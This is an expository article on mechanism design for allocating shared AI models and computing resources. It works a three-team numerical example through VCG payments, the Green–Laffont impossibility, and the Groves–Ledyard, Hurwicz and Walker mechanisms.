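# Mechanism design for decentralised control of shared AI and computing resources

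## Shared resources, private preferences and message games

Mechanism design is the part of economic theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested people will bring it about. It reverses the approach of game theory, which takes the rules as given and predicts how people will play. Leonid Hurwicz founded the subject in papers from 1960 onwards, and in 2007 he shared the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (Chremos and Malikopoulos, 2022) illustrates the idea with Maskin's example of dividing a cake. An adult wants each of two children to think they have at least half, but doesn't know how the children value the pieces. If one child cuts and the other chooses, both are content without the adult needing to know.

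Teams inside a company may share one computing system, and so may separate firms. *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2019) gives the example of firms that share time on a supercomputer they own together. The operator knows what the hardware costs, but each party alone knows what another week of training is worth to it. Each has a reason to misstate that value if the answer affects its bill.

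### One level for all, or a stock to divide

A shared model and a shared cluster require different decisions from their operator. When three teams use the same model, longer training changes it for all three, so the operator has to choose one level of training for everybody. One team's use of the model takes nothing from the others. Economists call such a resource a public good, whoever owns it. GPU-hours are limited, so if a cluster has 1,000 a week and one team takes 600, 400 are left for the others. The operator must decide how many each team gets, and the total cannot exceed the cluster's capacity.

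We start with the shared model, which the operator trains for y units of compute at a cost of 12 per unit. Team i values the result, in money, at A_i y − y², where A is 22 for team 1, 16 for team 2 and 28 for team 3. Each additional unit is worth less to a team than the one before, and eventually more compute makes the model less valuable to it. For team 2 this happens after 8 units, perhaps because a bigger model answers too slowly for its purposes.

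A team that pays t_i has utility A_i y − y² − t_i. This is called *quasi-linear utility* because it equals the value of the allocation minus the money paid. Each unit of money is worth the same to the team at any wealth, so adding 10 to team 1's bill always makes it worse off by exactly 10. This assumption is convenient but open to doubt, and nearly all the results below depend on it.

Because money counts equally for everyone, the operator can add the teams' values up. The total surplus is

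(22 + 16 + 28)y − 3y² − 12y = 54y − 3y²,

which is greatest where 54 − 6y = 0, at y = 9. The surplus there is 243. Put in terms of marginal values (what one more unit is worth to a team, A_i − 2y), the optimum is the level at which the three marginal values sum to the marginal cost. At nine units they are 4, −2 and 10, and they sum to 12. This is the Samuelson condition, after the economist Paul Samuelson, who set it out in 1954.

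An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no agent can do better without another doing worse. Providing eight units is not Pareto-efficient. A ninth unit would cost 12, and would add 5 to team 1's value and 11 to team 3's while reducing team 2's by 1. If team 1 paid an extra 4, team 3 paid an extra 10 and team 2 received a rebate of 2, the payments would cover the ninth unit and every team would be better off by 1.

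Dividing a stock leads to a different condition. Suppose the same three curves described the value of private compute and the cluster had 18 units to divide. The best division gives the teams 6, 3 and 9, and each team's last unit is then worth 10. *Mechanism Design*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, contrasts private goods, where people face one price and take different amounts, with public goods, where they get one amount and should face different prices.

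### The parts of a message game

A *mechanism*, or message game, consists of a set of messages each agent may send, called its *message space*, and a rule, called the *outcome function*, that turns all the messages into an allocation and payments. In one of the simplest mechanisms for the shared model, each team sends a positive or negative number for the compute it wants to add to or subtract from what the others request. The operator trains the model with the total compute requested and bills each team a third of the cost. Each team's message space is the number line, and the outcome function gives y = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and t_i = 4y. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism*, a paper on public-goods mechanisms that also gives standard definitions, lists this rule as a special case of the "proportional tax".

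A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of messages from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Suppose for a moment that all three teams have A = 22. Each pays 4 per unit, so each wants the level at which 22 − 2y = 4, which is nine. The messages (3, 3, 3) are then an equilibrium, and so are (9, 0, 0) and any others that sum to nine. All of them give the optimum. The rule therefore achieves *full implementation* for identical teams: an equilibrium exists, and every equilibrium gives an outcome the designer wants. The word "every" matters, since an operator whose game has one good equilibrium and one bad one cannot count on getting the good one. (Usage varies. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, calls this weak implementation, and keeps "full" for mechanisms whose equilibria also reach every outcome on the designer's list.)

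With the real values of 22, 16 and 28 restored, team 1 still wants nine units at 4 per unit, but team 2 wants six and team 3 wants twelve. Whatever the total is, at least two teams want a different one. Each team can move the total wherever it likes by changing its own number, so no equilibrium exists and the rule does not implement any outcome.

Two more requirements concern money. *Budget balance* means that payments add up exactly to the cost, or to zero where there is no cost to cover. Three bills of 36 add up to 108, the cost of nine units of compute. Some mechanisms balance only in equilibrium, while others balance whatever messages the agents send. The difference matters to an operator who has to pay for electricity while the teams are still adjusting their requests. *Individual rationality* means that no agent ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. With bills of 36, the three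 teams net 81, 27 and 135, compared with zero if there is no model. Billing team 2 for 70 would violate this condition, because it values the nine units at only 63.

### Free riding and false signals

One alternative to a mechanism is to let each team decide how much to pay. Suppose the three identical teams from before, with A = 22, can each buy training for the shared model at 12 per unit. A team compares the price with its own marginal value, 22 − 2y, and stops buying once the total reaches 5. If the other two have already bought five units between them, it buys none. But at five units, the next one is worth 12 to each team, or 36 in all, and costs 12. The optimum is still nine units, and stopping at five reduces the surplus from 243 to 195.

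This is free riding, and the surplus it loses depends a good deal on how tastes are spread. With values of 22, 16 and 28, only team 3 buys any units. It buys eight, which gives a surplus of 240, 3 below the maximum. The unfairness is more striking than the waste, because team 3 pays the whole 96 and nets 64, while team 1 pays nothing and nets 112.

If the teams will not pay enough voluntarily, the operator might ask them for their A's, work out the best level, and charge each team its own reported marginal value per unit, known as a Lindahl price. If every team reports honestly, team 3 pays 10 per unit, 90 in total, for a net gain of 81. If it claims an A of 22 instead, the operator trains for eight units and charges it 6 per unit. Team 3 loses a little value but saves 42 on the bill, so its net gain rises to 112. *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes Samuelson's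 1954 warning that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". He had understatement in mind, but a payment rule can just as easily provoke exaggeration. Under an equal split of the cost, team 3 pays 4 per unit whatever it reports, so it would inflate its A to push the level towards twelve.

### Making honesty the best policy

William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, working separately between 1961 and 1973, found payments that remove the incentive to misreport valuations. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, agents report their valuations, the operator picks the best level given those reports, and each agent pays for the harm its presence does to the others.

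Each team starts with an equal share of the cost, 4 per unit. Without team 3, the joint value of the other two, net of their shares, would be 30y − 2y², which peaks at 112.5, at 7.5 units. At nine units it is 108, so team 3's presence reduces the others' net value by 4.5. Team 3 pays that amount plus its share of 36, or 40.5 in total, and its net gain is 130.5. If it claims an A of 22, the level falls to eight units, and if it claims 34, the level rises to ten. Either claim lowers its net gain to 127.5.

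Honest reporting is best for a team in general under these payments. A team's gain equals its own true value plus the others' reported values, net of the cost, minus a number that its own report cannot affect. The team therefore wants the operator to maximise the sum of those values net of the cost, and an honest report leads the operator to do so. This holds whether or not the others are honest. A message that is best whatever the others send is a *dominant strategy*, and a mechanism in which honesty is a dominant strategy is called *strategyproof*. This is a much more robust prediction than Nash equilibrium, because a team need not know or guess anything about the other teams.

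The weak point of both versions is that their payments do not balance the budget. Groves's original version pays every agent the sum of the others' net values, which in the three-team example means subsidies of 486 to secure a surplus of 243. Clarke's version, used in the calculation above, charges team 1 only its share of the cost, because the other two teams would still choose nine units without it. It charges teams 2 and 3 an extra 4.5 each, so the operator collects 117 for compute that costs 108.

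The Pittsburgh slides give an example in which one payment rule collects too little and another collects too much. A $300 project is worth $0, $150 and $200 to three people. If each pays the cost minus the others' reported values, the payments are −$50, $100 and $150, which leaves the project $100 short. A revised rule sets the payments at $100, $100 and $150, which is $50 too much. It also violates individual rationality, because the first person pays $100 for a project that is worth nothing to them.

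Groups can game VCG even though single agents cannot. Green and Laffont (1977), in *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, point out that under Groves's original payments any two people can secure a very good outcome for each other by both announcing enormous valuations. Clarke's version is less vulnerable, but groups can still game it. If teams 1 and 3 each add 3 to their reported A, the level rises to ten and together they gain 2.25, though team 3 has to compensate team 1 for taking part.

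### The Green–Laffont impossibility

If the operator returned the extra 9 by giving 3 to each team, the size of the refund would depend on what the teams report. Team 3 could then raise its own refund by exaggerating, so honesty would no longer be its best policy. The operator would instead have to destroy the money or give it to an outsider, and either way the teams do not reach a Pareto-efficient outcome among themselves.

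No other payment rule avoids this problem in general. Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, showed that the mechanisms with dominant strategies and efficient decisions are exactly those in Groves's class. The designer can only add to each agent's payment a term that does not depend on that agent's own report. Green and Laffont's 1979 impossibility theorem extends this result: when agents may have any quasi-linear preferences, no mechanism can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, choose efficiently and balance the budget.

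The case of two teams shows why. If they report A₁ and A₂ and each has the same y² term as before, VCG collects (A₁ − A₂)²/8 too much. To keep both teams honest, team 1's refund can depend only on A₂ and team 2's only on A₁. The total refund is then a function of A₁ plus a function of A₂, which cannot always equal the excess because the square contains the product A₁A₂.

With three teams, the operator can refund the whole excess without any team's refund depending on its own report. The excess is now the sum of the squared gaps between each pair of reports, divided by 24. Each gap involves only two teams, so the operator can give that part of the excess to the third team. Team 1, for example, gets the part that involves teams 2 and 3.

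| Team | Share of cost | Harm to the others | Refund | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A = 22) | 36 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 (A = 16) | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 |
| 3 (A = 28) | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 |
| Total | 108 | 9 | 9 | 108 |

Honesty is then a dominant strategy, the level is nine and the budget balances. Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, credit the discovery for this quadratic family to Groves and Martin Loeb. The result depends on the operator knowing in advance that diminishing returns lower every team's value by exactly y². If the teams also differ in how fast their returns diminish, and that rate is private, the excess no longer splits into such pieces. Laffont and Maskin prove that no balanced mechanism exists for a family in which only the curvature is private, however many agents there are. They guessed that the quadratic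 family was the only interesting exception, but Liu and Tian (1999), in *A characterization of the existence of optimal dominant strategy mechanisms*, found others under a condition that loosens as the number of agents grows. Still, an operator who does not know what its users value will rarely know the exact shape of their valuations.

The designer must therefore relax one of these requirements, and one option is to give up a little efficiency. Nath and Sandholm study mechanisms that ignore the preferences of one agent, which they call a "sink", and give that agent the leftover money. With team 3 as the sink, the operator trains for 7.5 units and the surplus falls from 243 to 236.25. Nath and Sandholm prove that, with three or more alternatives, every deterministic mechanism that is strategyproof and balanced and treats the alternatives alike must have such a sink. They also prove that the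 worst-case loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of agents n grows. This is quite a good trade-off for a large user base, though perhaps not for the agent whose preferences are ignored. Another option is to require only that honesty be best for each agent on average, given its beliefs about the others. Efficiency and balance are then compatible, but the designer needs to know the probability distribution of everyone's valuations. That is a demanding requirement for a designer who started out not knowing the valuations.

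The third option is to require only Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, remark that results for Nash equilibrium had been more encouraging because it is a considerably weaker requirement. In equilibrium, a team's message has to be best only against the messages the other teams actually send. The drawback is that the team must know those messages or learn them by trial and error.

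Ledyard and Groves (1977) gave the first specific mechanism of this kind in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*. They let people understate their preferences and free ride, but designed a tax that makes the resulting equilibrium efficient anyway. Each agent sends a single number, whereas VCG generally needs a whole valuation function. The design also uses the quadratic exception. Healy and Jain (2017) explain in *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms* that the number can be read as a parameter of a quadratic approximation to the agent's true preferences, and that the budget balances because Groves mechanisms balance for quadratic preferences.

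## The Groves–Ledyard mechanism

Splitting the cost equally failed because the three teams wanted different levels at the same price. Groves and Ledyard (1980) remark in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* that the equilibria of such a rule are efficient but "rarely exist". Their 1977 mechanism keeps the fixed shares and adds a charge that depends on how far a team's message is from the others' messages. Each team then faces its own price for one more unit, and at the right prices all three want the same level.

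### The tax

As under the equal split, each of the n agents sends one number, m_i, and the operator provides the total, y. Agent i then pays

t_i = (κ/n)y + (γ/2)[((n − 1)/n)(m_i − μ_i)² − σ_i²].

Here κ is the cost of a unit and μ_i is the average of the other agents' messages. The variance of those messages, σ_i², is the sum of their squared distances from μ_i, divided by n − 2. The operator can set the punishment parameter, γ, to any positive number. The formula needs at least three agents, since with two it would divide by zero.

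The first term is an equal share of the cost, though unequal shares also work if they add up to one. The squared term penalises an agent for departing from the others' average, and doubling the distance quadruples the penalty. The variance term is a rebate meant to return the penalty money, and it is larger the more the others disagree among themselves. An agent's own message cannot change its rebate, so the rebate does not affect what the agent wants to send.

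For the three teams, with κ = 12 and γ = 6, the tax simplifies to

t_i = 4y + 2(m_i − μ_i)² − 1.5(m_j − m_k)²,

where j and k are the other two teams.

### Why the equilibrium level is efficient

Write v_i(y) for agent i's value from y units. If the agent raises its message by a small amount, the level rises by the same amount. Per unit, its share of the cost rises by κ/n and its penalty by γ((n − 1)/n)(m_i − μ_i). The second expression equals γ(m_i − y/n), because y/n is the average of all the messages, including the agent's own. The agent's best message is the one at which the marginal value equals the marginal tax:

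v_i′(y) = κ/n + γ(m_i − y/n).

The right-hand side is the agent's personal price for one more unit. An agent that sends an above-average message faces a price above κ/n, and one that sends a below-average message faces a lower price, which can be negative.

In equilibrium this condition holds for every agent, so we can add the n equations. On the right, the n copies of κ/n add up to κ, and the gaps between the messages and their average add up to zero. The marginal values on the left therefore sum to the marginal cost κ, which is the Samuelson condition. The argument works for any positive γ, and the operator does not need to know anything about the agents' values.

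### Why the budget always balances

The cost shares add up to κy, so the budget balances if the penalties and rebates cancel. Let Q be the sum of the squared gaps between the messages and their overall average. An agent's gap from the others' average is n/(n − 1) times its gap from the overall average. Squaring the gap from the others' average, multiplying by (n − 1)/n and summing over the agents gives total penalties of nQ/(n − 1).

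For the rebates, removing agent i from the group lowers the sum of squares from Q to Q − (n/(n − 1))(m_i − y/n)². Over all n agents, these reduced sums add up to nQ − nQ/(n − 1), or n(n − 2)Q/(n − 1). The variance formula divides this by n − 2, which again leaves nQ/(n − 1). Both totals have the same factor γ/2, so they cancel.

This calculation doesn't use the equilibrium condition, so the budget also balances off equilibrium. For example, if the teams send 5, 1 and 6, the operator provides twelve units and the taxes are 15, 87 and 42, which add up to the cost of 144. Chen and Plott (1996), in *The Groves-Ledyard mechanism*, call the variance term crucial for this reason, though it complicates each agent's decision. They also describe a laboratory version from 1979 that balanced only in equilibrium, so whoever ran it had to know the equilibrium to balance the budget.

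### The three teams at γ = 6

Rearranging the equilibrium condition gives each agent's message:

m_i = y/n + (v_i′(y) − κ/n)/γ.

At nine units the teams' marginal values are 4, −2 and 10. Subtracting the equal price of 4 from each gives 0, −6 and 6, and dividing by γ = 6 gives 0, −1 and 1. Adding the average message of 3 gives messages of 3, 2 and 4.

| Team | Message | Share of cost | Penalty | Rebate | Tax | Value | Utility |
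|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A = 22) | 3 | 36 | 0 | 6 | 30 | 117 | 87 |
| 2 (A = 16) | 2 | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 63 | 24 |
| 3 (A = 28) | 4 | 36 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 39 | 171 | 132 |
| Total | 9 | 108 | 9 | 9 | 108 | 351 | 243 |

If team 3 sends 5 instead of 4, the level rises to ten, its tax rises to 51 and its utility falls to 129. If it sends 3, its utility is also 129. Team 1 does best out of the penalties and rebates because its message exactly matches the average of the other two teams' messages, which differ from each other.

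The personal prices at this equilibrium are 4, −2 and 10, the same as the Lindahl prices. But team 3 pays 39 instead of the 90 it would pay under a Lindahl scheme, because here the price of 10 applies only to a small change in the level.

A higher punishment parameter leads to smaller punishments in equilibrium, because the teams send messages closer together when departures are penalised more heavily. The net penalties shrink in proportion to 1/γ. At γ = 1 the messages are 3, −3 and 9 and the taxes are 0, 54 and 54. At γ = 12 the messages are 3, 2.5 and 3.5 and the taxes are 33, 37.5 and 37.5. The level is nine in both cases. In Chen and Plott's five-person design, the equilibrium messages range from −1 to 3 at γ = 1 and are all about 1 at γ = 100.

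### Where the formula came from

The teams paid the same taxes of 30, 39 and 39 under the VCG mechanism with refunds. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* explains the connection. Groves and Ledyard imagined a VCG mechanism in which agents may report only preferences from a particular quadratic family, and then rewrote it, rather than starting with equal shares and looking for a penalty.

In the three-team example, suppose the operator assumes that every team's value has the form A_i y − y² and asks only for A_i. It then provides (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ − 12)/6 units. Team i's part of that total is (A_i − 4)/6, so the team can send this number directly as its message. Reports of 22, 16 and 28 become messages of 3, 2 and 4. In terms of these messages, the VCG charge for the harm a team does to the others is 2(m_i − μ_i)² and its refund is 1.5(m_j − m_k)², which are the penalty and the rebate at γ =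 6.

In the running example the operator's assumption about the curve is correct, so at γ = 6 each team's best message is the same whatever the others send. The mechanism's main advantage appears when the assumption is wrong. Suppose team 3's value is really 19y − y²/2, so its marginal value falls more slowly than the operator assumes. Its marginal value at nine units is still 10, so nine is still the best level, and the messages 3, 2 and 4 are still an equilibrium. By sending 4, team 3 in effect reports the value 28y − y². That report is false, but its slope at nine units is correct, and only the slope there matters for the Samuelson condition.

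The team no longer has a dominant strategy, because its best reply is now 3 plus a fifth of the sum of the others' messages. If the others sent a total of 10 instead of 5, its best reply would be 5 instead of 4. The Groves–Ledyard mechanism needs only the slope at the optimum to be right, not the whole curve as VCG does.

### Teams that lose by taking part

Now let the A's be 22, 10 and 34. They still add up to 66, so nine units is still best and the surplus remains 243. The teams' marginal values at nine units are 4, −8 and 16, their messages are 3, 1 and 5, and their taxes are 12, 48 and 48. Team 2 values the model at only 9, so its tax of 48 leaves it 39 worse off than if it had stayed out. Team 1 gains 105 and team 3 gains 177.

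Most of team 2's loss comes from the equal share, under which it pays 36 for something worth 9. The net penalty adds another 12. A higher γ would reduce the penalty but could not bring the loss below 27. Team 2 cannot avoid the loss by changing its message either, because it would have to send −8 to bring the level down to zero, and its tax would then be 282.

Unequal shares would help. If team 2 paid no share and the other two paid half each, the three teams would gain 76, 7 and 160 at γ = 6. Groves and Ledyard allow such shares, and even negative ones. But the operator would have to know which team to exempt, and if it asked, every team would have a reason to claim the exemption. Lindahl prices on every unit would avoid forced losses, and the other teams would then pay team 2 instead of team 2 being charged.

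Groves and Ledyard acknowledge that their tax can leave someone worse off than if they had kept what they started with. A government can collect such a tax, and a company can perhaps impose it on its own teams, but separate firms that share a cluster can leave. If team 2 left in this example, the mechanism would stop working, because the formula needs at least three teams. In their laboratory, Chen and Plott dealt with the risk of losses by giving every subject some money at the start.

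### Does an equilibrium exist?

With quasi-linear utility, an equilibrium is easy to construct. The operator's best level y solves the Samuelson condition, and the message formula then gives each agent's message, with the messages summing to y. If each agent's marginal value falls as the level rises, its utility is concave in its own message, so no other message does better. Any other equilibrium must satisfy the same equations, so there is only one. Under these conditions the mechanism achieves full implementation.

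This construction assumes that everyone can pay. The 1980 paper's model is much more general. Consumers have limited wealth, there may be many private and public goods, and the value of money to a consumer may change with wealth. Groves and Ledyard's 1977 efficiency result would have nothing to apply to if such economies had no equilibrium.

Groves and Ledyard found that their mechanism may have no equilibrium even when a Lindahl equilibrium exists. In their counterexample, all consumers but one would spend everything they have on the public good, and the remaining consumer is indifferent to it. The indifferent consumer sends a low message to keep its tax down and pays a penalty because its message differs from the others'. The penalty money lowers the others' taxes, and they spend the savings on more of the public good. The public good would then cost more than the wealth of the whole economy,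 and the indifferent consumer would owe more than it owns whatever message it sent.

To rule this out, they assume that every Pareto-efficient allocation leaves at least a certain amount of private goods. The required amount shrinks as γ rises, which makes sense because the penalties shrink too. They also set each consumer's cost share in proportion to its wealth above a subsistence level.

Their proof first lets bankrupt consumers choose the cheapest message available and has solvent consumers cover the deficits. A standard fixed-point theorem then gives mutually consistent prices and choices. The assumption about private goods implies that nobody is bankrupt at that point, so there are no deficits to cover and the point is an equilibrium of the original mechanism. The result covers a wide class of economies, but the mechanism can still force losses on consumers that fall short of bankruptcy.

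### Several equilibria

The mechanism's equilibrium may not be unique when a public good changes the value of private consumption. Page and Tassier (2008), in *On the Existence and Stability of Inefficient Boundary Equilibria*, study agents with identical wealth and tastes who value private consumption more as the level of the public good rises. Their example is beachfront property, which is worth more when the sea is clean.

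Such agents can end up in unequal positions that sustain themselves. An agent that pays a high tax has less private consumption for the public good to enhance, so it wants less of the public good and sends a low message, which leads to a high penalty. Bergstrom, Simon and Titus (1983), in *Counting Groves-Ledyard equilibria via degree theory*, found one such equilibrium for every possible minority of agents, with the minority sending a low message and the majority a high one. That makes three for three agents and 1,023 for eleven, in addition to the equilibrium in which all send the same message.

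The equilibria that Bergstrom and his co-authors found are all efficient, though unfair. Page and Tassier show that they are also unstable, and that further, inefficient equilibria can appear if the operator sets a minimum message. In these, a minority sends the minimum while the others send high messages and collect the minority's penalties. The inefficient equilibria are stable, and Page and Tassier noticed them because simulated agents kept reaching them. Removing the minimum does not solve the problem, since the two groups' messages could then move apart forever. A high enough γ removes the unequal equilibria, and so can a tight limit on messages. An operator whose users have roughly quasi-linear utility need not worry about these equilibria, but they are a reason to check that assumption.

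### Large groups

Muench and Walker (1983), in *Are Groves–Ledyard Equilibria Attainable?*, accept that an equilibrium exists and is optimal, but doubt that a very large group could reach it. Arifovic and Ledyard (2012), in *Individual evolutionary learning with many agents*, summarise the objection as a dilemma about γ. Repeated best replies become unstable if γ stays fixed as the group grows, but increasing γ with the group to keep the process stable leaves agents with almost no reason to take part carefully.

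Both problems appear if the running example has 100 copies of each team, 300 in all. Suppose the cost per team stays at 4 per unit, so nine units is still best, and γ stays at 6. If the level is one unit too low, with the shortfall spread evenly, each team responds as if it alone would correct the error and adds about a quarter of a unit. Together they overshoot the optimum by about 74 units, and the next correction is far larger.

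Raising γ to 600, in proportion to the number of teams, fixes this. But a team then loses little by copying the others' average instead of working out its best reply. In the original group of three, team 3 loses 6.75 by copying. With 30 teams and γ = 60, such a team loses about 0.32, and with 300 teams about 0.03. If all 300 teams sent the same message and the level were stuck at six, the group would lose 2,700 in surplus, yet no team could gain more than 0.12 by changing its own message. The level could stay there if working out a best reply took even a little effort.

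Arifovic and Ledyard reply with simulations in which γ rises in proportion to the number of agents. The time to reach equilibrium then depends on γ divided by the size of the group, not on the size itself. If five agents converge in ten rounds at γ = 50, a hundred do so at γ = 1,000. Each simulated agent holds 200 candidate messages, changes a few at random, and repeatedly compares pairs, keeping whichever would have given it a higher payoff in the last round.

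This answers the worry about instability well, but the worry about effort less well. The comparison depends only on which message would have earned more, not on how much more, so a gain of 0.03 counts as much as a gain of 6.75. People who find the calculation tiresome may behave differently. Arifovic and Ledyard had matched their learning model to human subjects only in groups of five. Chen and Plott's subjects, who did better at γ = 100 than at γ = 1, also played in groups of five.

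The objection is weaker when only a handful of teams share a model, because a careless message still noticeably reduces the sender's payoff. It is also weaker when software sends the messages, because a program needs very little computation to find a best reply. Even then, the program would need an estimate of its owner's valuation accurate enough for a gain of 0.03 to be meaningful.

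## Hurwicz's and Walker's mechanisms and Lindahl prices

The Groves–Ledyard tax can leave a team worse off than if it had stayed out, mainly because the team owes a fixed share of the cost. In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed charging each participant a personal price per unit, which removes this problem.

### Lindahl's personal prices

Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012), in *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, describe the procedure in modern terms. The operator gives each team a price per unit, so that the prices add up to the cost of a unit, and each team requests the level it wants at its price. If the requests differ, the operator has to find other prices. The three teams in the example have the same valuations as the paper's laboratory subjects, and at prices of 4, −2 and 10 they all request nine units. Each team's marginal value then equals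 its price, so the marginal values sum to the marginal cost and the level is efficient.

| Team | Price per unit | Bill | Value | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A = 22) | 4 | 36 | 117 | 81 |
| 2 (A = 16) | −2 | −18 | 63 | 81 |
| 3 (A = 28) | 10 | 90 | 171 | 81 |
| Total | 12 | 108 | 351 | 243 |

No team can lose, because at its price it could have asked for zero units and paid nothing. The team that lost 39 under the Groves–Ledyard tax, when the A's were 22, 10 and 34, would gain 81 at Lindahl prices. The teams gain equally in this example because every value has the form A_i y − y², so a team that pays its marginal value on each unit gains y², whatever its A. If team 3's value were 19y − y²/2, its price would still be 10 but it would gain only 40.5.

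The operator doesn't know the marginal values and can't learn them just by asking, because each team gains by understating its A, as we saw with team 3. In the Nash equilibrium of this reporting game, the teams claim A's of 10, 4 and 16, and the operator trains for three units instead of nine. Each team gains 45 instead of 81. Thomson (1979), in *The Equilibrium Allocations of Walras and Lindahl Manipulation Games*, analyses games of this kind and remarks that some agents gain from general manipulation while others lose. Here all three lose, though none would do better by reporting honestly while the others did not.

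### Hurwicz's construction

Hurwicz's solution, in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979), was to let the agents set one another's prices. The public-good version is usually written with two numbers per agent: a proposed level, a_i, and a non-negative price number, p_i. The operator provides the average of the proposed levels. With the agents arranged in a circle, so that agent 1 follows agent n, agent i's price per unit is

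q_i = κ/n + p_{i+1} − p_{i+2},

and its bill is

t_i = q_i y + p_i(a_i − a_{i+1})² − p_{i+1}(a_{i+1} − a_{i+2})².

The middle term is a penalty for proposing a different level from the next agent's. The last term gives agent i the penalty that the next agent pays, so the penalties cancel across the group. The prices add up to κ because each price number appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The budget therefore balances whatever messages the agents send.

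An agent's own price number affects only its own penalty and other agents' bills. The agent faces no penalty if its proposed level matches its neighbour's, and if the levels differ, it can avoid the penalty by setting its price number to zero. So nobody pays a penalty in equilibrium, and each agent can in effect choose the level at a price it cannot change. It chooses the level at which its marginal value equals that price. When all the agents choose the same level, the outcome is Lindahl's. In the example, the teams could all propose nine units and send price numbers of 7, 1 and 1, which give prices of 4, −2 and 10.

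Corchón (2007), in *The Theory of Implementation*, points out that the standard market model needs an extra agent, the auctioneer, to set prices, and assumes that traders take those prices as given even when this goes against their interests. Under Hurwicz's rules, the agents set the prices themselves, and each agent takes its own price as given because its own messages cannot change it.

### The market version

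The same idea works for a divisible private good, where everyone should face one price. Suppose the three teams each own six of a cluster's 18 units of compute and value private compute according to the same curves as before. In a simple version of the market mechanism, each team announces a price and a proposed trade, positive for buying and negative for selling. Each team trades at the average of the prices the other two announce. Its trade is its own proposal minus the average of the others' proposals, so the trades always sum to zero. A penalty for announcing a price that differs from the others' average leads all three to announce the same price.

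When the price is 10 and the teams propose 0, −2 and 2, team 2 sells three units to team 3 for 30. The teams end up with 6, 3 and 9 units, which is the efficient division, and teams 2 and 3 each gain 9 from the trade. Economists call this a *Walrasian* allocation, after Léon Walras, because each trader gets what it most wants at the going price and the amounts bought and sold match.

Off equilibrium, the teams may name different prices and the payments may not sum to zero. As with the VCG refund, the operator can split the imbalance into pieces that each involve only two teams and pass each piece to the third team. Each piece is zero when its two teams name the same price, so the adjustment does not change the equilibrium bills.

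Schmeidler (1980), in *Walrasian Analysis via Strategic Outcome Functions*, constructed another game whose equilibria coincide with the Walrasian ones. The game's equilibria are also *strong*, meaning that no group of traders can profit by changing their messages together. Later demand-and-price games for network capacity adapt this approach to links and machines with fixed limits.

### Walker's mechanism

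Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, needed only one number per agent. The operator provides the sum of the messages, as under the equal split, and agent i pays

t_i = (κ/n + m_{i+2} − m_{i+1})y.

For the three teams, the prices are

- team 1: 4 + m₃ − m₂
- team 2: 4 + m₁ − m₃
- team 3: 4 + m₂ − m₁.

Each message raises one team's price and lowers another's by the same amount, so the prices always add up to 12 and the budget balances. If the teams send 5, 1 and 6, the operator provides 12 units at prices of 9, 3 and 0, and the bills of 108, 36 and 0 add up to the cost of 144.

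An equilibrium requires each team's price to equal its marginal value. Adding up these conditions shows that any equilibrium level must satisfy the Samuelson condition, so it must be nine. The marginal values there are 4, −2 and 10, which gives

m₃ − m₂ = 0, m₁ − m₃ = −6, m₂ − m₁ = 6.

These equations determine the differences between the messages but not their levels, and any two of them imply the third. The messages must also sum to nine, which gives a third independent equation. Teams 2 and 3 must send the same number and team 1 must send six less, so the only solution is −1, 5 and 5. The bills are then 36, −18 and 90, the same as the Lindahl bills.

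The same steps work for any number of agents from three up. The differences between the marginal values and κ/n sum to zero, so the gaps between messages around the circle are consistent, and the total then fixes the messages. A team's bill is proportional to the level, so if its marginal value falls as the level rises, its utility is concave in its own message and a locally optimal message is also globally optimal. With quasi-linear utility of this kind there is exactly one equilibrium, so the mechanism achieves full implementation.

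The operator can also multiply the difference between the neighbours' messages by a positive number, λ, which Walker set to 1. With λ = 2, the equilibrium messages become 1, 4 and 4, but the prices and bills stay the same. In the Groves–Ledyard mechanism, by contrast, changing γ changes what the teams pay.

Walker's rule uses one number per agent. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* cites a 1981 result by Fumitake Sato that any mechanism reaching Lindahl allocations needs at least that many if each agent responds only to its own preferences and the common messages. But Walker's rule is unstable in practice, because teams that keep adjusting to one another's messages tend to move away from the equilibrium.

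The price rule cannot treat the other two teams alike, so the circle raises team 3's price when team 2 asks for more and lowers it when team 1 does. Guoqiang Tian showed in 1990 that other unequal weights on the others' messages also work. Suppose instead that each team's price were 4 plus some function of the sum of the other two messages. When all three teams send the same number, their prices are equal, so each must be 4 and the function must be zero. This is true whatever number they send, so the price could never move from 4.

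### The right to cancel

Under Walker's rules, any team can cancel the project by sending minus the sum of the other messages, which sets the level and every bill to zero. In the example, team 2 could do this by sending −4. It prefers to send 5, so it must be at least as well off as it would be with no model. The mechanism is therefore individually rational in equilibrium, as long as the operator accepts whatever negative number a team needs to send.

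This protection is weaker than it may seem. Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018), in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, note that Hurwicz guaranteed only that agents would not end up worse off in equilibrium. They distinguish three stronger guarantees, where a "safe" message is one that cannot leave the agent worse off: the agent has a safe reply to any given messages from the others, a single message that is safe whatever the others send, or an equilibrium message that is always safe.

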